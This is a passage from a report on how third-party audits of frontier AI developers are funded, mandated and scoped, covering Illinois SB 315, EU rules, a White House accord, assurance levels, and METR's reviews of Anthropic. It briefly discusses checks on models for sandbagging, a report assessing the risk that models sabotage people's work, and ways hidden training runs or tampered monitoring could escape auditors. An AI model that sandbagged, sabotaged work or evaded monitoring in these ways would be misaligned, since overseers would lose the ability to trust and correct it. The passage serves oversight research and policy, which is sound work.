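Neutral assignment is the best feature of the plan, because it was part of the package of changes that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment. It works less well when there are few auditors. A lottery between two firms, for example, gives a developer a good chance of getting the one it prefers.

The opt-in fee is harder to defend. The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, unless customers or government buyers insist on an assigned audit. A member could also commission a second audit from a firm it preferred and advertise the more favourable result. The Senate's 2010 plan for credit ratings had the same weakness. A clearly marked public register of assigned audits would at least let readers distinguish them from audits that developers commissioned themselves.

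### Insurers

Brundage and colleagues think insurers have a natural reason to hire auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. An insurer could require an audit before covering a developer or a business that depends on the developer's models. Insurers have already shown some interest. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that writes its own standards, donates to AVERI, and Brundage told Kahn that AVERI often talks to insurers.

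Insurer-funded audits work best for ordinary losses, because an insurer pays nothing above the policy limit. Suppose a $1 million audit would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the policy pays out at most $100 million, the audit would save the insurer only $500,000 on average, so the insurer has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save society an average of $50 million.

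The insurer may not face even that much of a loss if the law doesn't hold the developer responsible, so Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws. They also warn that AI risks can be global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. A developer can also go without insurance or find a less demanding insurer. Insurance could lead to many useful audits of common failures, such as data leaks and faulty software, but it is a poor way to pay for a search for rare catastrophes.

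### Public money

The British institute shows that a government can fund evaluation on a much larger scale than charities have. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a fraction of the British budget. Members of Congress put its allocation at $10 million in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that far too small for CAISI's tasks. The two figures may measure different things.

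NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut total funding for laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described these cuts as part of hundreds of millions of dollars in proposed cuts to science and technology agencies. An administration can evidently protect AI evaluation while cutting other research, but the next one could reverse that choice. Britain's multi-year plan gives its institute more security but does not guarantee its funding, and the yearly amount has already fallen by 9 percent from its 2025/26 level.

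Governments also have their own interests in the results. NIST says it is expanding CAISI to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. An agency with that mission has a reason to hesitate before publishing a finding that would drive away an American developer's foreign customers. Public funding can make an evaluator independent of developers, but Brundage and colleagues found that governments seldom publish their assessments, with the UK institute a partial exception.

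Governments can pay others to do the work instead. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming, after commenters warned that the companies that hire auditors can capture them. Britain has a small programme of this kind, the UK institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The largest grant would not have paid for the credits used in METR's investigation, so grants of this size suit focused research better than full audits.

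### Grants and the donors behind them

Unlike the other options, grants let universities and civil-society groups study a model that no developer, insurer or official has asked anyone to examine. But recipients depend on their donors, and in AI the same few donors make many of the grants.

*Funders* lists the larger gifts Epoch AI has received. Epoch AI is the source of many of the compute estimates used in debates about thresholds. The gifts with a published amount total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $48 million, or 96 percent. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI and FAR.AI, and gave Apollo its earlier grant. These organisations have separate boards and staff, but if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several of them would lose money at once.

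Some donors have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Employees who donate to AVERI may hold shares in the companies whose audits it hopes to shape. Brundage told Kahn that these employees know damaging secrets and want more accountability. He may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check their motives, which is a good reason for METR's stricter rule.

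Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, though it looks for projects on which it keeps editorial independence. It also invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these will rise in value when AI advances quickly and its research matters most. That may be sensible financial planning, but it gives an organisation that informs regulators a stake in the industry's success. This conflict of interest does not show that anyone has altered a finding.

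Donors also influence which questions get asked. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million specifically for a tracker of data centres, and Sentinel Bio pays for work on biological AI models. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments using private information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. They knew of none that examined a developer's safety culture. This pattern may be partly due to donors' fears, but it may also arise because developers decide which tests to invite.

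Grants can also end abruptly or arrive too late to keep good staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring while AI companies were rapidly raising pay. The highest-paid member of METR's technical staff on its 2024 tax return earned about $244,000. Experts who leave for a developer take years of experience to the companies being audited.

Having several donors reduces the first of these dangers. Brundage states in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of AVERI's funding, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others as funders. The effect of losing the largest donor matters more than the number of donors, because an organisation with twenty donors is still fragile if one provides 70 percent of its income.

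An endowment would make an evaluator more independent, because donors cannot threaten to withhold money they have already given. At a payout of 4 percent a year, an endowment of about $206 million would cover METR's 2024 spending indefinitely. Five companies that each contributed $50 million to an assessment fund could provide that in a single year. But an endowed evaluator that became lazy or careless would be hard to discipline, so the endowment would need outside reviewers, perhaps with the right to move the money elsewhere.

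Publishing funding sources is useful and takes little effort. Outsiders can calculate how much Epoch AI depends on one donor only because it publishes a list of its funders. A good disclosure would list each donor and the amount given, count free credits and staff time at market value, and state any financial interest the donor has in a developer.

### How far the evidence allows a ranking

Nobody has compared these options in AI. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model because there is so little evidence, and call for research instead. The Gujarat experiment supports independent assignment combined with rechecks, but it doesn't show whether a fund, a levy or a clearinghouse should provide the money.

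A compulsory levy with independently assigned auditors looks best on incentives alone, since a developer could neither choose a friendly auditor nor stop paying a strict one. It would require legislation that neither the EU nor Illinois has passed. A voluntary fund could start sooner and would be worth having in the meantime, particularly if its members committed for several years. Public institutes already work at a useful scale, so they are the safest choice for a government that wants more evaluation now. Grants are better suited to research and uninvited tests than to yearly audits, and insurance is best kept for the ordinary losses that insurers cover.

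Better evidence will be slow to arrive because the American compute thresholds cover perhaps a dozen developers, too few to repeat the Gujarat experiment, which compared hundreds of factories. A regulator could instead assign independent auditors to some parts of each developer's audit, let the developer choose the auditor for the rest, and have a third party recheck a random sample of both. Every developer would then have to open its records to people it had not chosen, and none of these funding methods can guarantee that access.

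## What do audit mandates require of auditors?

Illinois will be the first American state to make frontier developers open their records to an outside auditor. SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

California and New York nearly required audits too. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also tried to stop the Illinois bill. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Crowell & Moring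 notes that the state's House passed it unanimously.

### Who may audit in Illinois

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, however, the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's results, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other.

The Illinois act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares and loans presumably count. The audit fee can't, or every audit would be illegal. A consulting contract might or might not count, so the act might allow an auditor to sell a lot of consulting to the client it audits, as Arthur Andersen did. The act also doesn't limit how long an auditor may keep a client or how much of its income may come from one developer. A developer can replace an auditor after an unfavourable report, although it can't pay a bonus for a favourable one.

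The act relies on disclosure to deal with individual auditors' conflicts of interest. The report has to name everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts they have. An assessor who owned shares in the developer could apparently take part as long as the report disclosed this.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, sets more exact rules for auditors. An auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters being audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. A platform may not use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row.

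Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by bringing in specialists. The state doesn't license or approve auditors. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the standards accountants use for financial statements have no equivalent yet for frontier AI.

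The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding months later.

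### What the auditor checks

Illinois's AI safety act requires the auditor to check compliance with only one section, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident within 72 hours. Law firms have described the audit more broadly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on compliance with the act's obligations, and Crowell & Moring describes it as an examination of model risks and mitigations.

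This may be an oversight. The act lets developers comply with a suitable federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting. The act would therefore require more of a federal audit than of an Illinois one.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit relatively modest because it compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework and does not evaluate the model or whether its safeguards are adequate. If a framework treats a tenfold cut in the cost of a cyberattack as critical, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but not whether tenfold is a sensible threshold.

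The ban on misleading statements gives a determined auditor more scope to find violations. If a developer reported that its model completed 2 of 40 simulated attacks but left out that each attempt lasted only ten minutes, the auditor could call the report misleading and list it as a violation.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain every material deviation and describe the auditor's methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The finding on authority could be the most revealing part of the report, since outsiders seldom learn whether a safety team can overrule anyone.

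### What Illinois will publish

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, on much the same grounds that California allows.

Under Illinois SB 315, the state gets a redacted copy of the audit report, as the public does, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the public's redacted version with the state's audit report. Officials who ask for access to the report also see it "with redactions", so they can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

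The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days begin only when the report arrives, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

Skipping an audit could be cheaper than having one. Ten auditors at about $460,000 each, AVERI's planned budget per employee, would cost $4.6 million a year. If the attorney general counted the missing audit and the missing report as two violations, the developer would owe at most $4 million in the first year: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second. The difference is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the embarrassment of being the only developer without an audit will probably matter more.

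### Voluntary promises in Europe and Washington

Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their largest models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Illinois does not require outside testing. The code makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, and for a developer that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, so the second exception depends partly on how hard the developer searches.

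Six companies promised outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. The external assessment is in one respect more ambitious than the Illinois audit, because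 controls can fail even when a company has followed its own framework exactly.

But the accord is much vaguer about the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism is still fair.

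The accord also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

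Under these deadlines, companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor hired that early may end up advising on the standards, and Desai argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review.

Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, whose report will go to the board committee. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

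### California's register of auditors

California's audit legislation starts with auditors rather than developers. Transparency Coalition's October article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists California's SB 813 and AB 1405 among the measures that state legislatures enacted in 2026, but gives no signing date for either.

SB 813 calls for California's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly defines these organisations as AI auditors that the agency has designated for their expertise. They can check whether an AI system complies with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. AB 1405 creates a public register and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The bills' sponsors, Senator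 Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, announced in June that they would amend the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

As the coalition describes them, the two measures regulate auditors but don't require any developer to have an audit. A developer that wanted one would choose an auditor from the state's list and presumably pay for the audit. Still, the list could improve the Illinois audits, since Illinois has no way of its own to keep out unqualified auditors.

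The first Illinois audits could start before California has approved any verification organisations. The Illinois requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and in the June 2026 version summarised by CalMatters, the California agency has until the same day to act on the selection of these organisations. Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

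### Bills before Congress and in California

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law that would require audits twice a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the auditors as state-licensed verification organisations shielded from liability, but Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the federal centre CAISI would license them. Fathom is a nonprofit that has spent two years developing and promoting this model.

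The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Developers would presumably choose and pay their verifiers, while the government would decide only which verifiers could compete. A licensed verifier could therefore lose clients for being strict.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. It includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is killed or injured, so a verifier checking for unreported incidents would have more to look for than one in Illinois or California.

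Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other proposals. None of the three was law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model. A bad report could therefore delay a release, which gives an honest verifier more influence but also gives the developer more reason to want a lenient one. This makes it even more important that someone other than the developer chooses and pays the verifier.

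The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would select them, and taxpayers would pay them unless Congress charged the developers a fee. A developer couldn't dismiss them for a critical report, although an administration friendly to the industry could appoint lenient evaluators.

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, also relies on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and have continuing access. They could watch a decision as it happened instead of reconstructing it from records a year later. But legislators need to ensure that the developer can't pick a friendly evaluator or cut the pay of a difficult one, because someone in the developer's offices every day is already under more social pressure than a yearly visitor.

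### Lessons from hiring software and online platforms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. For example, if a tool selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, women have an impact ratio of 0.6. The law doesn't set a ratio at which a tool fails.

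In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these audits at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 percent, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no such tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as an audit mandate that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

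New York City had the power to investigate, but used it poorly. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

Illinois will probably avoid part of this problem because training compute and revenue determine which developers need an audit, and anyone will be able to compare the state's list of large developers with the published audits. With a dozen companies to check, it will be easy to spot a missing audit, though still hard to tell whether a published audit was done well.

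The Digital Services Act is a closer precedent, because it also covers a small number of very large companies. The European Commission designated the first 19 platforms and search engines in April 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. Some reports contained negative findings, so auditors will sometimes criticise the clients who pay them.

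But the best-known penalty under the act so far didn't begin with an audit. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over matters that included its blue checkmarks and advertising database. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared. Audits may have helped in less visible ways, but Europe's system would be much weaker if it relied on them alone.

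The audited company chooses and pays under all of these mandates and promises, although their other terms vary:

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Main limit on conflicts of interest | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | Employer or the tool's vendor | No part in making or using the tool; no financial interest | Public, in summary |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | No related consulting for a year before or after; ten-year limit | Commission; public, with redactions |
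| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Evaluator must be independent | AI Office; public, where needed for safety |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No financial interest on either side | State and public, with redactions |
| White House accord | Developer | None defined | Committee of the developer's board |

### Who checks the auditors?

In many industries, an accreditation body examines auditors' competence and impartiality before they can issue recognised certificates. AI already has limited certification of this kind. In January 2025 Schellman, Desai's firm, certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has orderly procedures, but it doesn't show that its latest model is safe to release. Desai also describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company,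 which combines an examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents. The service repeats the tests every quarter, which suits AI better than a yearly certificate because a developer may replace its model several times a year.

Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can point to it when a developer offers a contract with worse terms. But the standard is voluntary, so the developer can look for another evaluator who doesn't follow it.

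Oversight is stronger in American accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created after Enron, registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and punishes bad auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, AI auditors lack the licences, detailed standards and century of practice that accountants have, so they are unlikely to do better without inspection.

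A similar board for AI could inspect every audit, unlike the PCAOB, if the law covered only a dozen developers. It could also repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. California's register is a first step towards such a board, but registration alone can't show whether an auditor's work is good. The board would need its own experts, and would have to recruit them from the same small group that auditors and developers hire from.

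### Too few auditors, or the wrong kind of audit

The trade groups that opposed SB 315 argued that it was premature because AI has no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. They had an interest in avoiding the audits, but observers with less at stake share some of their doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, warns that third-party audits and other important parts of the plan rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

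Supporters reply that the profession won't develop until somebody has to hire auditors. NYU Stern's analysis notes that Illinois left about 18 months between signing the law and starting the audits, and predicts that the deadline will attract auditors and produce methods. The Digital Services Act gives this argument some support, since the platforms found auditors in time. The Illinois audit also needs less new science than its critics suggest, because an auditor can find out from records and interviews whether a developer ran the tests it promised, even if experts still disagree about how good those tests are.

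That reply raises another objection, that the audits will become box-ticking. A developer can easily pass an audit against a framework that promises very little. NYU Stern quotes one typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could show that a company had broken it. Auditors could help by listing the commitments that were too vague to check. Illinois officials could also issue guidance on what an adequate audit includes, as NYU Stern suggests, but somebody would still have to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

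Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It therefore recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. For the public, giving regulators evidence is a large part of an audit's purpose. But these legal risks might lead a developer to prefer an auditor who writes as little as possible.

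Critics also fear that certificates will protect companies more than the public. The earlier version of California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have offered legal protection to companies that took part in voluntary testing. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill's backers planned to change the type of protection. If a certificate helps a developer defeat a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

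The federal draft of June 2026 would have protected the verifiers instead. Supporters have a practical reason, since a small audit firm could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But a shield also lowers the expected penalty for leniency. Suppose an auditor would lose $4 million on average by being strict, and has a 10 percent chance of paying a $50 million penalty if it is lenient. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the auditor does better by being strict. If a shield removes $40 million of that penalty, the expected penalty falls to $1 million, which is less than the auditor would lose by being strict. Congress could limit this effect by protecting only auditors who acted in good faith and followed a published standard, and by letting the regulator withdraw the licences of the rest.

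The Illinois act preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, so someone injured by a model could still sue a developer that had passed its audit. The developer could offer the clean audit report as evidence that it had been careful. The injured person could ask the court for the unredacted version, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

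## How much can an auditor see, and how sure can it be?

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem with a model, even if one spent three weeks sending it questions and the other spent months reading the developer's records. Their conclusions deserve different amounts of confidence, but readers can't see this unless they know what each auditor was able to examine.

### What each kind of access reveals

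The public interface gives an auditor the least access. The auditor sees the model as customers do, with the safeguards switched on. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the ability or whether a filter blocked the answer. The auditor can find out by testing a version without safeguards. This also shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, or if a thief ran a stolen copy without them.

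An auditor with access to the model's internals can test it more thoroughly. If the auditor can adjust the weights (parameters), they can retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. They can also examine the model's internal calculations for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

None of these tests would reveal a second model that the developer had never mentioned, but training records and accounts of how the company used its chips might. Data on unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress, but the data show progress speeding up when the company's internal models are included.

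Governance documents and staff interviews help an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. A release checklist may show that the safety team approved a model, while an auditor may learn from an interview that the team had one afternoon to review it. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, an auditor who examined only a developer's well-protected public interface could miss that the model's weights were on a poorly secured server.

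### Four levels of assurance

To show readers how much an audit can support, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What could still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
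| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, collusion or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
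| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In the earlier example, a developer's model completed 2 of 40 simulated attacks. An AAL-1 auditor would run some attack tasks of its own and might get a different result. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, and so discover that each attempt lasted only ten minutes. If the developer had secretly trained a stronger model, only an AAL-3 or AAL-4 auditor would be likely to find out.

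In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if auditors and companies agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. If large investments started soon, they expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest.

The auditor's main obstacle is having to show that something did not happen. Suppose a developer owns 200,000 chips and the auditor can account for 97 percent of their working time. The missing 3 percent equals the work of 6,000 chips, which could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks if each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. To close that gap, the auditor would need reliable cryptographic records of what every chip had done and checks that nobody had tampered with the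 chips.

An Illinois audit also could not reach AAL-3, however much the auditor saw, because the developer pays for it and AAL-3 requires payment from someone other than the audited company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is probably the most revealing outside examination of a developer so far. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, or about six person-months in total. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

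METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. The length of the study, the internal data and the interviews resemble an AAL-2 audit, but METR's dependence on scores that Anthropic supplied is closer to AAL-1.

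METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

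METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a statement at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these confidential details because they might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

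An outsider can dispute the figure of 1.9 by choosing different tests or dates. The finding about bottlenecks matters more for the future, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

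In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants the scientists to be able to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Published evidence would also show which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, mainly because of the redactions.

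### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

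METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but it left out the company's own doubt, and readers of the public version alone could not have noticed the omission.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected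 from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic had also checked the August report by giving one of its own Claude models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft left out, misrepresented or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The check took 24 minutes, and the model's response began with a note about its conflict of interest. Such a check is quick and could catch careless omissions, but it can't replace an outside reader, because the developer trained the model and chose what it could access.

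### When are redactions reasonable?

An auditor who has read both versions of a document can at least tell the public whether the cuts seem fair. METR did this in October 2025 for a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four points:

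- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its stated reasons were good ones
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed and where its internal research stood. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people planning misuse, and found the redactions justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redactions, about how much more capable Opus 4 and 4.1 were than earlier models. Anthropic then described the kind of evidence it had shared with METR, without giving readers the figures.

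METR's redaction review is a good model for others, because readers learned where the gaps were and which ones mattered. METR still relied on documents and answers from Anthropic, so the review could catch excessive secrecy but probably not determined deception.

A developer can also leave sensitive evidence out of a report, which leaves nothing to redact. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) noted that there were no specific redactions to comment on, and did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. It did criticise the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall risk. A redaction review would be better if it covered the evidence a company relied on but did not publish, as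 well as what it redacted.

### Timing, scope and publication

A developer can weaken an audit without hiding any documents. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

METR's review of the August report appeared on November 5, just over sixteen weeks after the date of the models it discussed. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier speed, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in about seven months. The conclusion that the July models posed little risk may have been right, but by November it was weak evidence about the company's current risk.

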